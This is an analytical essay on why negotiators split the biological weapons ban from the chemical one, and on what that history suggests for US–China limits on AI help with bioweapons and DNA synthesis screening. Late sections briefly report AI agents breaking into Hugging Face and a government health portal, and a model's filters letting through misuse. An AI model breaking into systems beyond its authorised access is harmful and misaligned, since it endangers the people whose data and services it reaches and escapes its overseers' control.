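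The BWC fits the first arrangement, because it took effect without waiting for a chemical treaty. When the Soviet Union accepted a biological treaty alone in March 1971, it showed that it could tolerate a long wait for a chemical ban, which looks a little like the buyer's signal. But the model leaves out the danger that worried Roshchin and Khallaf. In the model, the buyer always values the second good at more than it costs the seller, so both sides have a reason to reach the second agreement eventually. In 1971, however, a chemical ban may have offered the United States nothing it wanted.

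*Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) comes closer to the critics' concern. In its model, two players bargain over one issue that is ready now and another that will be ready at an uncertain later date. Each player cares more about a different issue, and neither can make a binding promise about the second issue before it is ready.

Suppose two players have different favourite issues, and each values his favourite at 10 and the other at 5. If they settle each issue as it arrives and split both evenly, each gets 7.5. If they wait and bargain over both together, each can take most of his favourite and get nearly 10. Acharya and Ortner show that the players may therefore leave the first issue unsettled, even though it is ready. They are more likely to wait if delay does them little harm, if the second issue will probably be ready soon, and if their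 priorities are very different.

Nobody in Geneva could say when a ban on chemical weapons would be ready for agreement, and waiting for one would have left every country free to make biological weapons. It was therefore reasonable to settle the biological issue at once, even if that meant giving up a possible trade between the two.

Acharya and Ortner also let the players in their model settle part of an issue. The players then never left the first issue completely unresolved. They either settled each issue in full as early as they could, or settled some of the first and kept the rest to trade later. Mexico's plan for immediate national declarations, which would become binding only with a joint treaty, roughly followed the second pattern. In the model, players who could commit in advance on the second issue would always reach an efficient result. Article IX did not commit the parties in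 this way, because it promised only negotiations.

These models help explain why governments argued so long about the agenda. Fershtman (1990) showed in *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* that when parties disagree about which issue matters more, the order in which they negotiate the issues can change the final bargain. Each party then has its own preferred order, and the resulting bargain can leave both worse off than another they could have reached.

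### How long each ban takes

Roshchin and Khallaf were mainly worried about delay. Suppose a package covering both weapons has a 5 per cent chance of agreement each year, and a biological ban on its own has a 25 per cent chance. The package would then take 20 years on average (1 divided by 0.05), and the biological ban would take 4. If chemical talks make no progress until the biological treaty is finished, 16 of the 20 years remain. The chemical ban would then need a yearly chance of at least 6.25 per cent (1 divided by 16) to arrive, on average, no later than it would have in the package.

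| Yearly chance of a chemical ban once the biological one is finished | Average time until the chemical ban | Compared with the package |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 44 years | 24 years later |
| 5% | 24 years | 4 years later |
| 6.25% | 20 years | No difference |
| 10% | 14 years | 6 years earlier |

In every row, the biological ban arrives 16 years earlier with separation than in the package. If separation leaves the chance of a chemical ban at 5 per cent, the chemical ban arrives 4 years later, and separation is better unless a year of the chemical ban is worth more than four years of the biological one. If separation lowers that chance to 2.5 per cent, the chemical ban arrives 24 years later, and separation is better only if a year of the chemical ban is worth less than two-thirds of a year of the biological one.

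Britain was in effect counting on the outcomes in the lower half of the table, while the Soviet Union was warning of the outcome in the top row. The break-even figure also depends on whether the two sets of talks overlap. If work on chemical weapons continues at full speed during the biological talks, it loses no time, and a yearly chance of 5 per cent is enough to break even. The Geneva committee discussed technical papers on chemical weapons in 1971, but it put most of its effort that summer into the biological treaty, so the true break-even point was probably between 5 and 6.25 per cent.

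The history happens to resemble the second row. Counting from Britain's working paper, the biological treaty took just under 4 years and the chemical one a little over 24. This is very weak evidence of the real odds. With a yearly chance of only 0.25 per cent, a chemical treaty would have arrived within 21 years about one time in twenty, and with a yearly chance of 13 per cent, it would have taken at least 21 years about as often. Both calculations assume constant odds, but the odds clearly changed, since a chemical treaty was much more likely after the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987 than before.

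### Three alternative histories

A single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons by the mid-1970s would have required one of the superpowers to give way on inspection a decade before the Soviet Union did. Public pressure might conceivably have pushed Washington into an unverified chemical ban, but the pressure of 1969 had ended only the biological programme, which most officials were willing to lose. Washington only mildly wanted a biological treaty, so the offer of one would hardly have sped up its slow review of chemical weapons policy after 1972.

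A narrower ban on the most toxic chemicals, as Japan suggested, looks more plausible. But it would also have meant taking the easier part first, so it does little to support the case for a single treaty.

A full chemical ban in 1975 might not have been worth having either. Like the Soviet draft, it would probably have had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could have broken it as secretly as it broke the BWC. Governments might then have spent decades trying to add inspections, as they have with the BWC.

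If both sides had refused to move, there would probably have been no treaty on either weapon until the 1990s, after Soviet policy on inspection had changed. By that comparison, separation brought the biological ban 15 to 20 years sooner. The value of those years is harder to judge. The ban did not restrain the Soviet Union, or Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it. It did give Britain and the United States a legal basis for their protests to Moscow in 1990. It may also have led other governments that considered biological weapons to decide against them, but such decisions leave little evidence.

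A combined negotiation might even have delayed the chemical ban. Biological weapons were the easier issue in 1971 because negotiators had stopped seeking inspections for them. Once governments expected proper inspection, biology became the harder issue. They agreed on inspections of chemical plants in 1992 but failed to agree on visits to biological laboratories in 2001. If one treaty had covered both kinds of weapons, the dispute about laboratories could have delayed all of it.

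This history assumes that the Soviet Union would have insisted for two decades on a single treaty. It had privately told the Americans that it could accept less, and it might well have agreed to a separate biological treaty in 1973 or 1974 as relations improved. In that case, Britain's early start saved a few years at most.

Morocco's plan was a single treaty whose chemical half would have taken effect only after governments had solved the verification problem. The order of events would probably have been much the same. Negotiators would still have had to define the banned chemicals, decide which factories to inspect and write rules for the inspectors, and that work filled much of the 1980s. The main difference is that governments would already have accepted the chemical ban and would have been arguing only about when it started. The Reagan administration might then have found it more embarrassing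 to ask Congress for new nerve gas weapons. But the American and Soviet armed services would have foreseen this in 1971, and they might have stopped their governments from signing.

Of the three, the second seems the most likely result of a real refusal to separate the weapons. If so, separation brought the biological ban forward by between a few years and two decades. It probably did not delay the chemical ban by much, because the dispute over inspection would have blocked a serious treaty until about 1987 anyway. That conclusion would be wrong if stronger public pressure could have changed either superpower's position on inspection, which nobody can rule out.

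### Whether separation weakened the biological ban

Separating biological from chemical weapons made a treaty without inspectors easier to accept. Kissinger could not easily have told Nixon that complaints to the UN were good enough for a treaty that also covered nerve gas. Negotiating the two together would not have produced a treaty with inspectors in 1972, because the Soviet Union would have refused them.

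Signing the biological weapons ban early also made it harder to bargain for inspections later. When the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, it kept the benefits of the existing ban. A government that rejected the chemical treaty in 1992 would have had only the Geneva Protocol, which did not ban possession, so it would have given up more by refusing. As with Nixon's renunciation in the example above, once governments have the ban, those who want inspectors have little left to offer in exchange.

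This is a better criticism of separation than the claim that it delayed the chemical treaty, though it applies to any weak agreement that governments sign early. Otherwise, governments would have left biological weapons without a ban for perhaps 20 years in the hope of a stronger treaty, and the failure of 2001 suggests they might not have got one even then.

### The test bans of 1963 and 1996

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear tests. From 1958 they tried to ban all of them but could not agree on how to police underground explosions, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow three at most. That July the three governments set underground tests aside and within two weeks agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere,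 in space and under water, which they could detect without entering one another's territory.

A comprehensive test ban opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the partial treaty, and has still not come into force. During those 33 years, each superpower carried out more tests than it had before the partial treaty, nearly all of them underground.

The partial test ban looks like a good example of what Roshchin feared. Most of the public alarm had been about radioactive fallout, and the ban removed most of the fallout. The American Joint Chiefs also made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground testing, so the United States obtained the easier agreement partly by promising its armed services that it would continue the tests that were harder to ban. Laird had hoped for something similar when he supported giving up biological weapons to protect chemical ones,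 but the Senate did not make new chemical weapons a condition of approving the BWC.

But the comparison with the 1963 partial test ban probably exaggerates the risk for chemical weapons. Underground nuclear tests remained legal and were a good substitute for the banned ones, because weapons designers could learn most of what they needed from them. Chemical weapons were a poor substitute for biological ones, as Leonard argued in 1970. Holding out in 1963 also might not have produced a full test ban. Besides disagreeing over whether to allow three inspections or seven, the two sides had not settled what the inspectors could do or how large an area they could search, and the US Senate might have rejected the result.

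### The trade rounds

Trade negotiators have tried both methods. In the Uruguay Round, which began in September 1986, governments bargained over farm goods, textiles, services, intellectual property and much else as a single package. With a few exceptions, each country had to accept all the agreements or none. Ministers planned to finish in four years. In December 1990 a dispute over farm subsidies broke up the meeting meant to conclude the round, and ministers did not sign the package until April 1994.

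Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found some statistical support for linking issues in this way. In American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999, formally tying agriculture to industrial goods encouraged Japan and the EU to open their farm markets. Linkage helped governments overcome opposition at home, since a minister has more reason to resist angry farmers if failed talks would also mean lost export markets for manufacturers.

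Countries that refused the Uruguay Round package also risked losing trade benefits they already had, because the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement when the new World Trade Organization replaced it. Arms negotiators in Geneva could not apply this kind of pressure, since a country could refuse a chemical ban and keep its weapons without losing any existing benefits.

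The Doha Round of trade talks began in November 2001 as a package, but its rules allowed early agreements to take effect before the rest were ready. The talks had stalled by the summer of 2008. In December 2013 ministers split off the least controversial part, an agreement to simplify customs procedures. India, worried about losing leverage, blocked that agreement in July 2014 and relented in November after getting firmer assurances about its public food stocks. The customs agreement came into force in 2017, but governments never completed the rest of the round.

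The Doha Round had already been stuck for five years when the early customs agreement was reached, so the agreement did not cause the round's failure. At worst, it removed one of the last things that poorer countries could withhold. In the Uruguay Round, governments settled a hard issue by tying it to easier ones, as the non-aligned states had hoped to do with a single treaty on biological and chemical weapons. This worked because nearly every government wanted something in the package enough to accept losses elsewhere. By 1971 neither superpower valued the biological treaty enough to accept losses on chemical weapons in return.

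### The limits of a few cases

None of these early agreements quickly led to the harder one. The comprehensive test ban took another 33 years, the chemical treaty took almost 21, and the Doha Round never finished. These cases are enough to reject the idea that early success reliably creates momentum, but they do not show that early agreements cause delay. Negotiators usually separate out the easy issue when the hard one is already stuck, and stuck issues tend to stay stuck for a long time, so the hard issue might have taken just as long without the early agreement.

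The cases are not independent either. The end of the Cold War helped bring about both the chemical treaty and the comprehensive test ban, so both took a long time partly because the Cold War lasted so long.

Officials' statements from the time are probably better evidence of whether separation delayed the chemical ban than the length of the wait. If separation caused delay by relieving public pressure, someone in Washington or Moscow might have remarked after 1972 that demand for a chemical treaty had eased, or used the biological treaty as a reason to go slowly. American officials instead kept arguing mostly about verification and military need, which counts mildly against the critics of separation. But officials seldom record that nobody is pressing them, and the Soviet files that might contain such a remark are still closed.

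## Agreeing limits on AI and biology before a broader AI agreement

Governments that want to limit AI could start with biology, as Britain started with biological weapons in 1968. These AI-bio limits would restrict AI systems' ability to help make biological weapons, or people's access to that ability. A broader agreement on the most capable AI systems would also have to cover subjects such as cyberattacks, military use and the pace of development.

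### What the limits could cover

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American biosecurity, makes separate recommendations for general AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools and the making of DNA. An international agreement could cover any of these.

General models, such as chatbots and the software agents that companies build on them, can discuss almost any subject. An agreement could set a capability threshold (a level of biological skill at which extra rules apply) and require developers to test for it before releasing a model. Tests range from written questions about virology to trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help. If a model reached the threshold, its developer might have to filter dangerous requests, check who its users are or withhold the model.

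Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein data and produce biological designs instead of conversation. Governments could restrict these models to approved laboratories. They could also control the training data, on the theory that a model trained without data on the most dangerous viruses will be worse at designing them.

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company screens an order by comparing it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious, then fills, delays or rejects the order. An AI system can help someone design a pathogen, but that person still has to obtain physical material.

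Thresholds and access controls restrict AI directly, while synthesis screening is meant to stop people from acting on what they learn from AI systems. A government could therefore require screening without telling any AI developer what to build or release.

### Where the rules stand

Many of the existing limits are voluntary. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that it had reached one of its own chemical and biological capability levels but not the next. A company can change the levels it sets for itself, and its competitors may choose different ones. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis.

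The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes biological weapons among those risks.

Neither the United States nor China requires synthesis companies to screen orders. According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration withdrew its predecessor's screening framework in 2025 and promised something stronger, but had not yet produced it. A Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would force the Commerce Department and the White House science office to act, and two members of the House have a narrower bill. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

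Companies with roughly 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. They include two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, which belong to an international industry group whose members promise to check orders and customers. About 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, so if only the United States required screening by law, buyers could still turn to many suppliers elsewhere.

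### How much AI helps

The case for acting soon depends partly on uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system's help than with other available sources. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial of this question. They assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models or the internet without AI models while attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. They registered their plans in advance and had independent judges assess the results. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

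That is a difference of about one person, since roughly four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because a trial this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Companies had also replaced the tested models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

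AI helped much more in another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience worked on longer computer tasks. Participants with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but they did all of this work on computers. Together, the two studies suggest that AI had made biological knowledge easier to get before it did the same for laboratory skill, though a novice who knows what to do may eventually learn to do it.

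Evidence of AI misuse in biology is recent and limited, and it does not show that anyone came close to a working weapon. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Nathan Paxton notes that Anthropic had just documented its first incidents of misuse that could support biological weapons development. In one of them, Anthropic's filters let its model answer because the research was about making a pathogen less harmful. Google reported a single user who tried to create a weapons guide.

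Specialised models raise a different concern because they may help experts more than beginners. RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses an experiment in which scientists used AI to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Much of the argument for urgency concerns what may soon become possible, as it did in 1970, when American officials warned the Geneva committee about advances in genetics.

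### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

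In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, spent twelve hours in New York preparing for another summit. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent then said the next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats. He named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

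After the summit, the two governments published vaguer statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

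On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests could lead to a shared biological threshold, though Bessent did not describe them that way. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He reported nothing about biology, and it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue.

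The military understanding is also loose. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, defined a major military action, or said how much human involvement would be enough.

### Biology first, or something broader

ChinaTalk argues that synthesis screening belongs on the agenda of the US–China talks because it is narrow, is fairly easy to verify and would place little burden on AI developers. Neither government wants another pandemic. China has another reason to act because many of its developers release open models, which users can download and run without the original safety filters. ChinaTalk also reports that leading Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but have weaker safeguards.

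ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In "contingent" cooperation, each side holds back only because the other does, so each must worry about cheating. In "demonstrated" cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has. Screening can be demonstrated cooperation, because an American screening law would make Americans somewhat safer even if China did nothing. Chinese screening would then make both countries safer still.

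Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an AI-bio agreement "disconnected from reality". He argues that governments reach agreements when they share a sense of danger, as the superpowers did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In his view, China and Russia do not seem willing to discuss AI's risks seriously, and China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress. Biological equipment also has too many peaceful uses for outsiders to police it easily, and negotiators once considered restricting breweries. He also thinks AI makes biological weapons easier to design but no easier to use.

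The BWC is a partial counterexample to Lewis's first point. The superpowers agreed to it without a shared crisis, largely because they thought biological weapons had little use. But the treaty was weak, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it, so Lewis could reply that a treaty without shared fear isn't worth much. His point that biological weapons are hard to use applies more to beginners than to a state or a well-equipped group. His claim that biological weapons have been used only in small terrorist attacks overlooks Japan's attacks in China.

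Others want much broader limits on AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing it was safe and the public strongly supported doing so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development and for global cooperation. Paxton counts Amodei among the Americans who want to keep China from sharing America's AI advantages, which would make a global agreement harder to reach.

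The case for a broad agreement is that the same models could cause several kinds of harm. A filter on biological questions would not stop a model from breaking into computer systems, and governments that have solved the biological problem may feel less urgency about other harms. On this view, governments should use the present alarm to agree on rules for the models themselves.

Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests a middle course. It calls for a permanent dialogue on many risks to both countries, including nuclear command, biological catastrophe, financial instability and crime. The dialogue would produce small agreements on particular subjects without attempting a comprehensive one. Bishop, who drafted the proposal with an AI model, doubts that the politics will allow it.

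Other subjects have also been proposed as the first step. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose starting with limits on AI around nuclear weapons and on autonomous cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. These limits would build on a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a system for reporting incidents. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations would allow.

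### How the proposals compare with 1968–1971

Any comparison with the BWC involves some guesswork because the United States and China have not yet negotiated a detailed agreement on AI and biology. The table compares the features that helped negotiators separate biological from chemical weapons with the conditions for two of the possible limits.

| Feature | Biological weapons, 1968–1971 | General AI models | DNA synthesis screening |
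|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what governments give up | Low for the United States | Low for help with weapons, very high for the models themselves | Low, since most large suppliers already screen |
| Boundary | Fairly clear except for toxins | Unclear, since medicine and weapons need the same skills | Fairly clear for known pathogens, less so for new designs |
| Action without waiting for others | American government | Some developers, and the European Union | Many suppliers |
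| Verification | No routine checks | Outsiders can test released models but not secret ones | Inspectors could place test orders |
| Source of pressure for the harder agreement | Public concern about gas and herbicides | Mainly concern about cyberattacks and agents that escape control | The same |

### What governments would give up

Nixon gave up weapons that most of his advisers thought the United States did not need. AI help with making biological weapons should be worth even less to a government that complies with the BWC, because it has already promised not to have them. A government that secretly wants them would value that help, but it could probably give its own scientists a model without filters.

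Limits on AI can still hold back useful research, because a model with less information about dangerous viruses may also be less useful for developing vaccines. ChinaTalk complained that its article was harder to research because Anthropic moved some users to a weaker model. The same practice could cause more serious problems for a drug company. Governments would give up the least by agreeing to screen DNA synthesis orders. ChinaTalk notes that these orders take days and drug development takes years, so a short check should make little difference. It also cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening saves £3.50.

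A broad agreement would require much more. At a press conference after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States and China could create safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A president who believes this will not accept limits on general AI in exchange for limits on biological misuse. Only separate talks would then produce an agreement, as when the West objects strongly in the example of the two blocs.

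### Where biology ends

AI's biological abilities are much harder to separate from its other abilities than biological weapons are from chemical ones. A general model uses the same reading, reasoning and planning skills to help a student do homework, a company develop a drug or a terrorist build a weapon. Improving those skills for one purpose may improve them for the others.

Toxins are the closest historical parallel to general models. Nixon ended the argument over how to classify toxins by giving up all toxin weapons, which he could do because the armed services had little use for them. General models are among the most valuable products in the world, so no government is likely to settle doubts about them by giving them all up. General models are also the main thing an AI-bio agreement would have to cover, whereas toxins were an awkward exception to a fairly clear distinction between biological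 and chemical weapons.

Negotiators could copy the BWC's test of purpose, which allows dangerous organisms for peaceful work. That test is already hard to apply to a laboratory, where an inspector can look at the equipment and the quantities. It would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer usually sees only what a user types. Anthropic's filters let through the research on a less harmful pathogen because its stated purpose was benign, but people can lie about their purpose.

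A threshold for biological capability avoids having to judge each user, but it may end up limiting general AI. A model could cross the threshold because it has become better at science in general. If filters could not reliably block misuse, the developer could comply only by withholding or weakening the whole model. Governments that objected to a broad agreement would then have the same reasons to object to a strict biological threshold. A looser rule requiring filters and user checks would be easier to accept because it would not limit the model's abilities.

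The boundary is clearer for specialised models, although general agents may increasingly be able to operate them for untrained people. It is clearest for synthesis orders, which are biological by definition. But an agreement to screen those orders would not regulate AI. It would reduce one danger from AI while giving governments little practice in setting thresholds, testing models or inspecting developers, all of which a broader AI agreement would probably need.

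### Acting without waiting for others

Britain's plan made little progress until the United States gave up its own biological weapons. Neither the United States nor China has done anything comparable about AI and biology. The American government has withdrawn its screening framework. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Some developers and most large synthesis companies have adopted limits voluntarily, but they cannot bind their competitors or their governments. The European Union has binding rules, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

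Either government could make screening compulsory before the other did, without giving up much. It would have less to offer in later negotiations, as the United States did after 1969, but it would lose very little by joining a weak agreement that made other countries screen too. The State Department's Richard Pedersen made the same argument about the BWC. The argument is stronger for screening than it was for weapons, because a country that screens does not become more vulnerable to one that doesn't.

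A government that acts alone also has to let rivals see what it is doing, or they may not believe it, as many Soviet weapons scientists did not believe Nixon. Paxton fears that if China now sees the United States trying to keep a powerful technology to itself, it may suspect American intentions in other areas, including biological weapons. A government that adopted AI-bio limits could reduce that suspicion by publishing test results or letting foreign experts repeat the tests. Full results might help people who want to misuse a model, so the government would probably have to share some of them privately.

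### Checking that others comply

Kissinger accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because he thought a country that cheated would gain little. The same argument applies to limits on AI and biology if their purpose is to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists. A state that secretly keeps an unfiltered model gains no obvious advantage over its rivals, although the model might leak. If the purpose is to stop states from using AI in their own weapons programmes, secret models matter a great deal, and they would be at least as hard to detect as secret laboratories.

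Synthesis screening is easier to check than anything Britain proposed in 1968. Inspectors could order harmless material that the screening should flag and see whether the supplier sends it. They would not have to enter the supplier's building or learn its trade secrets, which were among the main American objections to the 2001 inspection protocol for the BWC. Outsiders can also test the filters on a publicly available AI model by questioning it, but they cannot do this with a model that a company or an army keeps to itself.

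Partial compliance may not achieve much. ChinaTalk warns that a system can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one capable person finds the gap. As a rough illustration, if each supplier had an 80 per cent chance of screening its orders, a buyer who approached five at random would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one that did not (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If each had a 99 per cent chance of screening, the buyer's chance would fall to about one in twenty, so most of the benefit comes from bringing in the last few suppliers.

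This problem is worse with open-weight AI models. A government can order a supplier to begin screening next month, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A single developer outside the agreement could also supply a model to users worldwide.

Lewis's advice to keep the number of participants small is harder to apply to AI and biology. Two governments can negotiate faster than fifty, and the superpowers wrote most of the BWC between themselves. But after agreeing on limits, the United States and China would have to persuade every other country with a synthesis industry or a capable AI developer to join. In 1971 a country outside the treaty was mostly a threat if it wanted biological weapons itself, whereas a country outside an AI-bio agreement could weaken it just by having lax companies.

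### Pressure for a broader agreement

Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, feared that a treaty on biological weapons would relieve public pressure for one on chemical weapons. An agreement on AI and biology could have a similar effect if people's greatest fear about AI is a pandemic. Politicians could say they had dealt with the worst danger, and developers could point to the agreement when anyone proposed wider rules.

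Much of the recent alarm about AI, however, has come from incidents unrelated to biological weapons. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An agreement on DNA orders would not prevent more such incidents, so it seems unlikely to end public concern about them. But the protests about gas and herbicides in the late 1960s did not bring an early chemical treaty, so continuing public concern may not be enough by itself to bring a broader AI agreement.

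Developers may also have mixed motives. The heads of the leading AI companies asked for a screening law that would put most of the burden on DNA suppliers. Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, supported giving up biological weapons partly to protect chemical ones, and a company could similarly support screening partly to avoid limits on its models. ChinaTalk's account doesn't show that the signatories had this motive, and screening is a sensible policy either way. Still, their support for it is little evidence of whether they would accept stricter limits on AI.

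Success might instead build trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made this argument in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggesting that both governments might want to start with something relatively easy. He was talking about farm trade, and treated AI and computer chips as the hard subjects. The arms control and trade cases give little reason to expect that an easy first agreement would lead to much more. Joint work on screening could still be useful if it gave American and Chinese specialists regular contact and a procedure for sharing sensitive information.

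### A timetable for the harder agreement

Chemical weapons changed during the almost 21 years between the two treaties, but nerve agents posed recognisably the same problem in 1993 as in 1972. AI changes much faster. The models in the novice trial were out of date within about eight months. If some measured ability doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold during a four-year negotiation and about two-million-fold over 21 years. No such trend is likely to last that long, but negotiators could not reasonably expect a threshold written at the start of such a period to make sense at the end.

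AI is developing quickly, which strengthens the case for settling whatever governments can settle now and means that a long delay in the broader agreement would do more harm than the delay over chemical weapons did. Even if a broad agreement had a 20 per cent chance of being reached each year, there would be about a one in three chance of having none after five years. By then the systems that governments wanted to control might already be in wide use.

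A staged agreement would try to deal with both problems. Governments might make DNA screening compulsory within one year, adopt common biological tests for general models within two, and settle rules for other dangerous abilities within three. Morocco's 1970 plan had a similar structure but did not say who would decide whether governments had solved verification. Fixed dates would remove that excuse for delay, though governments could still miss them.

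A fixed date could also come too late for a technology that develops unevenly. Panjabi's idea of triggers suggests an alternative, in which a rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain level in an agreed test. But a developer that runs its own tests can delay one that it expects would trigger the rule. Governments could reduce this problem by applying the rule on a fixed date or when any model reaches the agreed level, whichever comes first. They would also need a way to update the tests without renegotiating the whole agreement.

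A deadline matters only if the government that caused the delay loses something when it is missed. Article IX of the BWC had neither a deadline nor a penalty. Cancelling the screening rules when later talks failed would punish everyone and make an attack easier. It would be better for an interim rule to take effect automatically, such as required outside testing before any new release, or for members to be allowed to refuse DNA orders from countries that missed the timetable. Trade negotiators used the threat of losing existing benefits to finish the Uruguay Round, and the threat of losing access to foreign suppliers and customers might give AI negotiators a little of the same leverage.

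Such penalties would make the first stage harder to agree on. A government that expected the later rules to hold back its AI industry might refuse to sign even the part on DNA screening. Negotiators could set firm dates for screening and common tests, where the costs are fairly low, and accept a weaker commitment on the rest. That would be more than Article IX provided, but either Washington or Beijing could still keep the most valuable AI systems free of agreed limits for as long as it wanted.
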